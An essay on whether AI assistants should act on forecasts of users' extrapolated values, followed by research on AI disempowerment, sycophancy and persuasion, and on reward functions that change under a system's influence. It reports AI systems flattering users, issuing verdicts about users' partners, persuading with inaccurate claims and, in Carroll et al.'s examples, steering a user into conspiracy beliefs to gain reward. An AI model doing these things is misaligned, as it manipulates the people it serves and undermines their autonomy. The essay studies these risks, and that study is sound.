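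Full information might not settle conflicts between values either. If facts don't determine how much weight Lena should give her father, knowing all of them won't necessarily help. Somebody would still have to decide how far she should trust her intuitions and how far she should simplify her principles.

Lena could choose the method herself. She might trust what she would think when calm more than when angry. But she may be as torn about the method as about the decision itself, and she could choose badly. Some people would happily pick a method that protected their present beliefs from new evidence.

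The AI could instead use the method that an idealised Lena would choose, but it would first need a method for idealising her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on one using the best system. A method also isn't justified just because the person it produces approves of it, since brainwashing could produce the same approval.

Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this circularity. He accepted that we can't define wisdom as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser. But he thought we could start with a plainer improvement, such as knowing more, ask our better-informed selves what wisdom is, and repeat. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Carlsmith's essay, similarly suggests taking small steps, with each version of the person approving the next.

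Small steps seem a sensible way to correct obvious problems. If Lena has slept well and knows how laying hens live, she can better say what she should look into next. But Christiano thinks the method soon becomes less useful, because after the obvious improvements it is still hard to say which further changes would be best. He adds that even simple steps can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

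### Two arguments and two Lenas

The order in which Lena learned things could also affect which values she ended up with. Suppose there are two arguments she has never heard. According to the argument from suffering, pain is equally bad whoever feels it, so a hen's pain counts as much as similar pain in a human. According to the argument from relationships, what we owe others depends on our ties to them, so her father has a claim on her that no hen could have.

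Each argument convinces Lena only if she hears it first. If she starts with the argument from suffering, the argument from relationships sounds to her like an excuse for favouritism. In the reverse order, the argument from suffering sounds cold to her, because it seems to treat her father as interchangeable with any other creature in pain.

| What Lena hears | After the first argument | After both arguments |
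|---|---|---|
| Suffering, then relationships | She gives equal weight to equal pain. | She still does, and hens become central to her life. |
| Relationships, then suffering | She gives most weight to people close to her. | She still does, and hens matter little to her. |

Let *v* be her present values, and let *S* and *R* be the effects on her values of hearing the arguments about suffering and about relationships. She ends up with *a* = *R*(*S*(*v*)) if she hears about suffering first, and with a different set of values, *b* = *S*(*R*(*v*)), if she hears about relationships first. Hearing either argument again changes neither *a* nor *b*, so both are stable.

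Both ideal Lenas have heard the same arguments and know the same facts. Both are consistent, and each can explain where she thinks the other went wrong. Each is glad she heard the arguments in the order she did. The present Lena has no view about either argument or about which to hear first, so her present values give no reason to prefer one ideal Lena to the other.

An AI could try to break the tie by averaging the two results, but hens would then get a middling weight that neither Lena accepts. It could have the two Lenas debate, but the winner might depend on who spoke first. Ten arguments can be put in 3,628,800 different orders, and the AI might find that 90% of them led Lena to care about hens. That would be interesting information about her, but to treat it as an answer, the AI would have to assume that every order counts equally, including those that begin with the most upsetting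 material, and Lena's values don't require that assumption.

Defenders can hope that such cases are rare, and that most people would reach similar values whatever they read first. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and adds that ideal selves who disagree about a lot might still agree about something. None of his own plausible ideal selves wants to spend his life eating bricks, and both of Lena's might want to ban the worst cages. Yudkowsky's proposal would treat the remaining disagreement as spread and leave the choice open. That seems sensible, but it means the extrapolation hasn't produced an answer.

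The real Lena will also hear one of the arguments first, perhaps because a friend lends her a book. People have always formed values through accidents like this. But an AI that foresaw both results could choose her values by deciding what she reads first, and then truthfully tell her that a fully informed Lena would approve.

### Whether there is anything to find

Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, argues in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that there is no set of values a person "really" wants. A hunter-gatherer may care most about hunting well and becoming chief. He might have become a vegetarian mathematician in other circumstances, but it would be strange to conclude that he really wants to prove theorems. Kruel thinks an AI powerful enough to shape everyone's world would also change the values it was trying to work out.

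Kruel argues that learning to reason better can replace people's goals as well as help them reach the ones they have. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people do better if both cooperate than if both betray, but each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Kruel imagines someone who tends to cooperate until she studies game theory and starts to betray people. She may have learned how to get what she already wanted, or she may now want something else.

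Some readers replied that she had confused herself, because if she cared about the other person, game theory gave her no reason to stop. This is a good reply to the example, but it doesn't settle whether years of moral philosophy would reveal a concern for hens that Lena already had or give her a new one.

Kruel also worries that more knowledge would remove desires that depend on ignorance, since people don't watch a film whose plot they already know. One reader replied, much as Railton would, that the better-informed self has to say what her earlier self should want, and she can recommend a film she doesn't want to see again. Another pointed out that *Star Wars* fans watch the same films many times.

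In the discussion below his post, Kruel raised a further worry that is harder to dismiss. He thinks research would lose much of its value if people lived alongside a machine that could answer any question, because the only problems left would be ones that people had chosen to solve the slow way. Several readers suggested that the machine could stop taking requests or leave some problems to humans, but Kruel thought it would have to turn itself off.

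Lena might feel something similar if her phone could predict what she would value in ten years. If her only reason for going to the hen rescue were to find that out, the forecast would make her Saturdays there pointless. But she also goes to look after the hens and have lunch with a friend, and a forecast can't replace either. Knowing the forecast might still lead her to watch for signs of the predicted concern instead of paying attention to the birds.

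### Predicting growth and growing

A correct forecast that Lena would learn to care about hens doesn't give her that concern or the ability to recognise a frightened bird. Similarly, if a medical school could predict perfectly which applicants would pass its exams, and gave them degrees without teaching them, its graduates wouldn't know how to treat anyone. On Callard's account of aspiration, the work of acquiring a value is also part of what makes it a person's own.

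The prediction itself may be much harder to make than it sounds. A model of Lena would have to capture whatever enables her to question her aims, as well as her present habits. A model trained on her grocery orders might predict next month's shopping very well, but running it forward for fifty simulated years might only produce more grocery orders, without showing how her values would change.

The developers would also decide what the simulated Lena encountered. If they wrongly assumed that hens feel very little, she would spend fifty years among such hens and conclude that hens don't matter. They would have to choose which of her responses to record. She might say that hens mattered, feel sad about them and still eat chicken on Sundays, and the AI would need a reason to treat one of these responses as her real values.

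A much more detailed simulation could be more accurate, but Yudkowsky worried that it might become a person. He wanted to avoid this, though he suspected that ruling it out could bias the extrapolation or block it on some questions. If developers did create such a person, and she spent years learning to care about hens, the Lena holding the phone would only have received a report of that other person's growth.

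Forecasts of what a person would come to value can still be useful. CEV was meant to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", so its predictions could protect people while leaving them to develop their own values.

### Someone still has to choose

Carlsmith charges idealising subjectivists with passivity because they treat their values as something to look up. Suppose Lena should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has full information. She asks whether to take a promotion. According to the theory, she should do whatever she would do in the situation she is already in. She still has to make up her mind, and the theory gives her no further help.

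The ideal Lena can't settle the question by consulting an even more ideal one, because the same problem would arise again. Eventually someone has to choose without copying another self's choice. Yudkowsky described a similar difficulty in 2004, writing that we can't get an answer from our volitions if consulting them is the only way we know of answering. He intended CEV to extrapolate the way people work on moral questions themselves.

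Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create themselves, throughout their lives and before they have all the information. A friend was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. What we would become under certain conditions is only another fact, and we have to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith is happy to use imagined selves as advisers, but trusts them less as they become harder to understand.

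He admits that he hasn't fully explained how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. Like Chang's account of commitment, his conclusion seems more convincing about Lena's career than about hens. If a hen's pain matters whatever anyone thinks of it, the views of an ideal self who knew more about hens might be useful evidence, but they wouldn't be what makes the pain matter.

### Telling, acting and steering

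Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred get his diamond. You could advise him to ask for box B, or open both boxes and let him look. You could also hand him box B, destroy box A, or secretly move the diamond into the box he has chosen. An assistant with a forecast of Lena's values could similarly tell her the forecast, act on it for her, or steer her towards the values it predicts.

If the AI only tells Lena what she would come to value, the decision is still hers. Arbital suggests that if a trustworthy and sufficiently intelligent AI says you would decide against eating cows after thinking about it, you have learned something about whether eating cows is right. If Enoch or Carlsmith is correct, you have learned less than that, but the prediction could still be worth knowing. Lena might look up the arguments that the AI predicts would change her mind and see whether they do.

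A forecast can also make itself come true. In the example with two arguments, if the assistant told Lena she would come to care about hens, she might become curious and read the argument about suffering first. If it told her she would come to care mostly about family, she might start with the argument about relationships. Either forecast would turn out to be correct, but neither would deserve much credit. The assistant would mislead her less if it described both outcomes, explained what led to each and said how confident it was.

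Yudkowsky was wary of an AI even telling people what they would come to value. He guessed that a CEV that argued with humanity or displayed its reasoning would harm people, who should invent their own philosophies, and he preferred one that would "shut up and help". That fear is reasonable when one AI is addressing all of humanity. But if Lena's assistant helped silently, she would have no chance to object, so telling her seems better as long as she has asked to know.

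Acting on a forecast is often harmless when the assistant only corrects a mistake of fact. In an example from Arbital, a friend asks for orange juice, there is none in the fridge, and you bring lemonade because you think he would want it. If Lena asks for eggs from outdoor hens but picks a misleading box, the assistant can suggest a better one, or swap it if she has allowed substitutions. This serves a value she already has.

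When the assistant replaces Lena's chicken with lentils because it predicts she will care about hens in ten years, it is serving a value she may never have. Yudkowsky thought that, in everyday life, one shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. By that standard, the assistant should ask before ordering the lentils. If it acts because hens are suffering now, it needs to defend that reason directly, since Lena's future feelings make no difference to the hens.

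The assistant has a better case for a brief delay when its user is about to do something she can't undo. Suppose she tells it to put all her savings into a cousin's chicken farm, with no way to withdraw them for ten years. If she had agreed to such delays beforehand, it could hold the payment overnight and tell her that it expects her to regret the investment. She could still send the money in the morning. Yudkowsky is similarly more willing to prevent things than to bring them about.

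Steering Lena towards the predicted values is much harder to defend. The forecast is of what she would value after learning more and reflecting. If the assistant produces those values by choosing what she reads and whom she meets, it skips much of the process that was supposed to give them authority.

Arbital's own account of extrapolated volition gives steering little support, because it holds that a pill that changes what you think is right shouldn't change what is right. So if the assistant's influence works like the pill, Lena's later approval can't show that it was right to influence her. Similarly, one of Kruel's readers argued that if humans designed a paradise for dogs, the dogs' lack of complaint afterwards wouldn't mean they would have chosen it.

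A defender of steering could cite Railton's wording, since his adviser says what the real person should want. But if the fully informed Lena wants the real Lena to care about hens, she would presumably also have views on how this should happen. She might recommend Saturdays at the rescue and object to secret changes to the news on Lena's phone. If the real Lena knows about the forecast and asks for help becoming that person, the assistant is closer to a coach, provided she can stop whenever she wants.

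### If people would rather do it themselves

Defenders of extrapolation can also reply that it would protect people's wish to grow unaided. If a wiser Lena would still want to work out her values for herself, an accurate extrapolation would include that wish, and the AI would let her do so. Yudkowsky designed CEV so that, if extrapolation showed that people would not want their extrapolated volitions put into effect, the system would replace itself with something they would want, or shut down.

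This is a good answer to the charge that extrapolation must end in control. It also fits Yudkowsky's guess that people would want little more than first aid. But it makes Lena's freedom depend on the forecast, and she might outgrow the wish that protects her. Many adults are glad their parents made them practise the piano. An ideal Lena might likewise look back on ten years of confusion about hens and wish somebody had spared her most of it.

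The present Lena may still want those ten years. Yudkowsky thought that between friends, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, though he said that different precautions apply to an extremely powerful AI. His main reason was that people extrapolate one another badly and are too eager to interfere for someone's own good. The same rule seems right for the assistant on Lena's phone until developers can show that it does better on both counts. The assistant can ask her whether she wants to make up her own mind about hens, without simulating fifty years of her life.

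## What is known about how AI assistants affect users' values

Researchers have begun to measure how assistants like Lena's affect their users. They have counted how often users ask for moral verdicts, and run experiments on whether people accept an AI's mistakes, become less willing to make up after a quarrel when it flatters them, or change their political opinions after talking to it. None of these is quite the same as a change in values, so each result's relevance to Lena depends on what the researchers measured.

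### What counts as an inauthentic value judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper lists Anthropic, which makes Claude, as the affiliation of two of its four authors, including the lead author.

Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit them. The definition doesn't depend on how much money or freedom she has, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values within it counts as empowered.

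Their example of an inauthentic value judgement is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the facts and thinks the forest matters. While discussing it with an AI, she comes under pressure, without noticing, to accept that economic needs should override protecting the environment. If she had started out caring more about jobs, pressure to put the forest first would count too. The judgement is inauthentic because it departs from her own values, whichever side it favours.

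Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep guiding principles, following Schwartz. They think developers should not train assistants to embody one set of good values for everyone, because values are something "each person must discover for themselves". They compare this to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's approach, which tries to restore people's ability to sense what matters to them. An AI therefore risks disempowering users if it replaces their value judgements with its own, even if the intent is good.

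This suits people who have lost touch with a value they already hold, like the banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens. It is harder to apply to Lena, who has never settled how much her career matters compared with her father. If she has no authentic judgement on that yet, it is unclear what an assistant could distort. Sharma and colleagues also call values "participatory", which may leave room for people to create them, but their measure still compares a judgement with values the person is assumed to have already.

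### Where distortion ends and learning begins

Sharma and colleagues don't treat every change of values as a harm. In their instructions to the AI model that rated the conversations, they say that people naturally learn and refine their values through reflection and dialogue. Deference isn't always harmful either, since children defer to parents and some adults choose to live under an authority.

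The model rated each conversation for "value judgement distortion potential", meaning how far the user handed moral judgements to the AI. The instructions illustrate four levels:

- None: a user spends ten messages asking how to treat a friend in an abusive relationship. The AI asks what worries her and what matters most to her, and she reaches her own conclusion.
- Mild: a user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the AI says it was disrespectful and immature.
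- Moderate: a user whose parents want him to study engineering, when he would prefer art, asks what to do. The AI says his parents are right and he should listen to them.
- Severe: a user asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person, or tells the AI that they trust its judgement more than their own across several parts of life.

If Lena's assistant told her confidently to put her parents before her career, the conversation would probably count as moderate, like the art student's.

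The scheme is good at detecting verdicts, the third degree of delegation, but would miss much of what worries people about the fourth. If an assistant secretly chose Lena's reading to make her care about hens, the model would find little evidence of it in their conversations. Even the series of questions that led her to turn down the promotion might be rated "none", because the assistant never told her what to think.

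### How often it happens

In the study, severe forms of disempowerment potential appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Anthropic's summary gives separate figures for each kind.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

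The three levels for value judgements add up to about 2% of conversations, roughly 40 times the severe rate. How one reads the study therefore depends a lot on whether one thinks the mild cases matter. Buijsman and colleagues worry about shifts that build up over many small decisions. Those shifts would mostly consist of mild cases, such as a blunt answer about dating etiquette, which seems harmless on its own.

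The overall rates also include many conversations in which values hardly come up. Around 40% of the conversations involved software development, where fewer than 1% had moderate or severe potential of any kind. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%, which is more relevant to someone who uses Claude to discuss her father's health and her doubts about moving away.

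Even a low rate can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 1 in 2,100, about 48,000 conversations each day would have severe potential to distort a value judgement. The study looked at each conversation separately, so we can't tell whether a few users would account for most of these or many users would have one each.

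The ratings are also rough. One Claude model first filtered out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and another rated the remaining 110,000 or so. A person rated 50 conversations on seven scales to check the second model, which gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A one-level error matters because mild cases were three times as common as moderate ones. In a separate check, the filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full process would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

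In the moderate and severe cases, users mostly asked Claude to judge other people, their own behaviour or whether a relationship could work. In one group of severe conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users they must leave. Users rarely argued back. Anthropic emphasises that users sought these judgements and Claude complied. This matters for autonomy because someone who asks for a verdict has more control than a cult member, although Anthropic decides how Claude responds.

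### Potential harm and actual harm

Nearly all these figures measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her own health, and so could harm her, though a good doctor doesn't.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases in which users' value judgements had actually been distorted.

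This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a conversation counted only if the user took a value from the AI and, in the same conversation, said she regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. A user who accepted the AI's verdict about her parents in March and regretted it in October would probably complain to a friend or start a new chat, so the count would miss her.

Requiring some sign of regret also excludes the changes that should worry us most. Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed into loving philosophy, wholeheartedly approved of her new values. If an assistant changed a user's values as thoroughly, the user would have no regrets and the classifier would not count the change. The researchers had good reason for the requirement, since without it they would have had to decide for users which values were really theirs. But it meant they could detect only changes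 that users had not fully accepted. They also found no true example to test the classifier on, so nobody knows how well it works.

Anthropic studied its own product, using conversations that outsiders can't see or check. It published results that don't flatter it, but Claude models did the rating. Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to differ for other companies' assistants, because those assistants behave differently and attract different users. They published their rating instructions so that other developers can repeat the analysis.

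### A rise over time, and users who approve

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not conclude that the new models caused it. The rates rose gradually over months, whereas a new model alone might have produced a sudden jump. People may have become more comfortable telling an AI about their problems. Different people may also have started leaving feedback. As models improved, for example, users would have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so personal conversations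 would have made up more of the sample even without becoming more common. A shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of thumbs up than average, for value judgements as well as for beliefs and actions. They may like getting a clear answer, or they may have a lasting wish to defer. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated an assistant that asked them what they thought.

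Users' apparent preference for disempowering answers matters because developers use people's ratings to train assistants. Many first build a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, and then train the assistant to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations in which the user invited the AI to take over. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each and let the preference model choose the best. Its choices neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor raised it much. So the preference model did not favor such answers as users appeared to, but it did little to discourage them. The invented conversations were deliberately difficult, and the program that graded the answers for disempowerment was inconsistent.

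### Flattery after a quarrel

Training on people's ratings can also encourage sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared people who used a sycophantic AI to discuss real conflicts in their lives with people who used a less flattering one. The first group was less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also trusted their AI more, thought its answers were better and said they were more likely to use it again.

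In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which may explain this effect. Suppose Lena has argued with her father about Sunday lunch. A flattering assistant could agree that he was unreasonable without saying anything false, and never ask how he saw the argument.

The experiment is closer to real moral decisions than most, but it measured only people's intentions in one dispute. Lena could decide not to apologise because she now thinks her father was in the wrong, and still value him as much as before. If this happened after every argument for several years, she might come to care less about making up with people, but that is a guess. Participants preferred the assistant that made them less willing to make peace, which gives some reason to doubt that users will protect themselves by switching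 to a more honest one.

According to Anthropic, sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but has not disappeared. The company also thinks flattery can't explain everything in its data. An assistant could make Lena's value judgment for her without flattering her, for example by telling her she was selfish to consider the promotion.

### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and careful thought. This differs from handing over some mental work, as people do with a calculator.

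They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers varied whether its advice was right.

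*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises results showing that accurate AI advice improved people's scores, while faulty advice made them do worse than people who had no AI. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

These experiments tested reasoning, not values. Anyone who doubts the answer about the ball can add up the prices in a few seconds. Lena can't check a verdict about her father that way, so she might surrender more easily. But she might also resist more, because she cares about her father and not about the price of a ball. Hills observes that people ask "why?" when told that a tax is wrong, but not when told how much it will raise, which suggests that they are more wary of moral claims. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

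The effect of AI advice on confidence may matter more for values. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The size of the stakes seemed to affect how far the advice replaced their own judgement. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so they don't know whether the effect is as strong with a more reliable one.

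Lena has good reason to say "I don't know" about hens for quite a while. If having an assistant makes people stop saying that sooner, they could spend less time trying things and reconsidering, even if the assistant never recommends a particular value. Nobody has tested this on questions about what matters.

### Changing people's opinions on purpose

The best evidence that AI can change what people think on contested questions comes from research on political persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

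The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people 8.3 points further than the unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than that. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

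The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Groups of persuaders that made more factual claims per conversation were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. People were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

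This is a problem for the idea that supplying facts and arguments is the safest degree of delegation. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by giving information. If Lena asked about laying hens and received forty claims in ten minutes, some wrong and all on one side, she would still technically be drawing her own conclusion. An assistant that hasn't been told to persuade her may be much more balanced, but these experiments didn't test one.

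In a fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average gift by about 21p compared with an unrelated chat. Professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p.

Most of the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

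One conversation with a very persuasive AI still had a small effect on people's political opinions months later. An opinion about one policy is also narrower than a value and probably changes more easily. An AI could persuade a woman to support a ban on cages by convincing her that it would cost little, without making her care more about hens. A single chat with an assistant is therefore unlikely to transform Lena's values. But she might talk to hers every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. The participants were also paid to take part and were talking to an unfamiliar AI, whereas Lena may have trusted her assistant for years.

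Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, as evidence that chatbots can change people's moral stance. A changed stance on a moral question is not the same as a lasting change in what a person cares about.

### What would show a loss of autonomy

None of these studies follows people's values over several years of using an assistant. Sharma and colleagues examined separate conversations, and the experiments mostly recorded what people thought or did soon afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also mention two randomised trials of longer AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to users' well-being. But well-being isn't the same as values. A person could become happier because an assistant had lowered her ambitions, or less happy because it had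 helped her notice the suffering of animals.

Even a long study would need to separate the assistant's influence from everything else that changes people between 30 and 35. Researchers could do this by randomly giving 2,000 people one of two assistants for five years, one whose advice leaned slightly towards family and one whose advice leaned slightly towards achievement. If the two groups' answers to a values questionnaire diverged, the assistants would almost certainly be the cause.

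That would show influence, but not necessarily a loss of autonomy. Children of ambitious parents and children of home-loving parents also turn out differently on average. The researchers would have to find out how the participants now held their values, and philosophers have proposed conflicting tests of whether a value is a person's own. The researchers could ask participants to explain a view and apply it to a new case without the assistant, or check whether they reconsidered when a fact they had relied on turned out to be false. They could also tell participants which way their assistant had leaned and ask whether they still stood by their values.

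Suppose many of the people with the family-minded assistant now put their parents first, couldn't say why, and still thought they should live nearby after learning that their parents would rather they didn't. That would be strong evidence that they had lost some autonomy, but only if they were worse at explaining and reconsidering their values than similar people who had no assistant. Plenty of people can't explain why family matters to them, even without an AI's influence.

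Their reaction to learning about the lean would be harder to interpret. If they felt manipulated and disowned the value, that would count against the assistant. If they didn't mind, they might have made the value their own, or the assistant might have shaped how they felt about being influenced. Researchers would have to decide before the study which reactions would count as a loss of autonomy. Otherwise, they could read almost any result as support for what they already believed.

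Researchers would also have to decide how to interpret a lack of change. If Lena's answers were the same at 35 as at 30, a questionnaire would show no effect of the assistant on her values. But she might have spent those five years following the assistant's weekend plans, which were based on what she already liked, and never visited the hen rescue.

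## Designing a procedure that respects gradual change

An assistant can go wrong by holding Lena to what she liked at 30, or by adjusting to everything she says and mistaking a bad week for a new outlook. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser built around one person's values can "drop anchor" and keep to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever she now values or hopes to become.

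### Three reasons to disown a value

Lang imagines an adviser that models both the person its user is and the person he wants to be, and gives advice meant to bring the first closer to the second. A lapsed vegetarian, staying with a generous host who serves meat, asks whether he should eat it. The adviser reminds him of the vegetarian he wants to be, and he answers that he doesn't recognise himself in that description.

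When someone rejects a value his adviser has attributed to him, the adviser may have misunderstood him from the start, he may have changed, or he may still hold the value and be disowning it because it is hard to live up to. If he says he never cared about it, that suggests a misunderstanding, and if he says he no longer cares, that suggests a change. But someone making excuses could say either. Suppose a utilitarian finds that her theory would require her to give away much of her income, and decides that no correct theory could require so much. She may have reached that conclusion sincerely, or she may have reached it so that she can keep the money.

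Lang borrows a distinction from Callard between two kinds of conflicting desires. Some desires only compete for time, as when a traveller with one day in a town has to choose between a hike and a concert. Others conflict over what counts as a reason. A vegetarian can crave meat because it tastes good while believing that the taste is no reason to eat it. In the second kind of conflict, Lang would have the adviser support the person's considered view by default, since the person has thought about it and usually has a history of living by it.

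The default has to be open to challenge, because the weaker view may be the beginning of a new value. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. An adviser that held Huck to his considered values would have told him to turn Jim in.

Lang therefore wants the adviser and the user to reason together, each explaining their doubts to the other. The user has to defend only the claim that he has changed, not the new value itself. The adviser may press him, and can ask for more explanation if the change is sudden, large and poorly explained than if it is small, but it can't veto the change. If the evidence remains unclear, the adviser should leave its picture of him unchanged until it learns more.

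This is a sensible way to handle the vegetarian, though the signs Lang suggests looking for are weak. Lang treats a feeling of self-betrayal as evidence that the person still holds the old value, but people who leave a religion they have stopped believing in often feel that too. Lang also worries that a user may accept a false description of himself because the adviser seems to know him so well, and then come to fit it.

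### Whose values should judge the change

An adviser that knew exactly how a person had changed would still need a standard for deciding whether to go along with the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order her a burger. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier.

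The earlier Alice has a claim because she foresaw the temptation and gave instructions about it, but so does the later Alice, because she is the one eating the burger. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a compromise. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises it as the view that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves.

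Suppose Lena gave hens a 0 out of 10 at 28 and gives them a 4 now, at 30, and her assistant expects her to give them a 9 at 35. If her present self counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the combined figure is 4.25. If her future self counts for 60%, her present self for 30% and her past self for 10%, it is 6.6. She would need a reason to prefer one set of weights, and she would have to assume that a 4 at 30 means the same as a 4 at 35.

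The assistant can also affect the last of the three scores. If it filled her Saturdays with other things, Lena might give hens only a 2 at 35, and the combined score under the first set of weights would be 2.5. A system that followed the combined score could therefore change its own answer by changing what Lena values. Pettigrew's approach is more helpful when a person's values will change in the same way whatever anyone does. At 30, Lena may care very little about a comfortable old age, but she can be fairly sure that she will care about it at 70, and it seems right to let the older Lena have some say over her pension.

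### The same problem in mathematical form

Developers usually train a system to maximize a fixed reward function, which scores each outcome. Carroll and colleagues replace this with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. The state of mind, written θ, covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change both θ and the outside world. The person can then score the same event differently before and after the system has influenced her. If no course of action is best by every θ she could reach, they call the situation normatively ambiguous.

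Their simplest example is Bob, who never wants to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. Bob scores the first showing −100 by his original standard and each later one 100 by his new standard. If the system adds up the scores Bob would give at the time, it breaks even after two showings and comes out ahead after three, so it will convert him if it plans at least three showings ahead.

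Using only Bob's original standard avoids this, provided that the system learned his preferences before he saw a conspiracy theory. If it learned them afterwards, it would follow the same rule and convert him again every time he recovered. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find a weakness in each. Six of the rules differ in whose standard they use.

| Whose standard counts | Weakness | What it could mean for Lena |
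|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy. | It soothes her unease about meat. |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she finally approves. | It makes her love hens, or forget them. |
| The person at the start | It can lock in her early preferences. | It plans her life at 40 by her tastes at 30. |
| The person she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her do better than that. | It ignores what she learned from its questions. |
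| One privileged version, such as an idealised self | Somebody has to choose the version. | It serves one of two equally plausible ideal Lenas. |
| Every version she could become | It may permit nothing except inaction. | It does nothing that any possible Lena would think worse than no help. |

Serving a person's starting values can even drive the person away from them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would motivate him to write, then keep him writing after he came to hate it.

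The remaining two rules are meant to remove influence altogether. One requires the person's values to develop just as they would have without the system, and the other has the system consider only its next action. A system that looks one step ahead can't plan a year-long campaign to change Lena, but it may still offer her clickbait, because the harm to her trust comes after the click.

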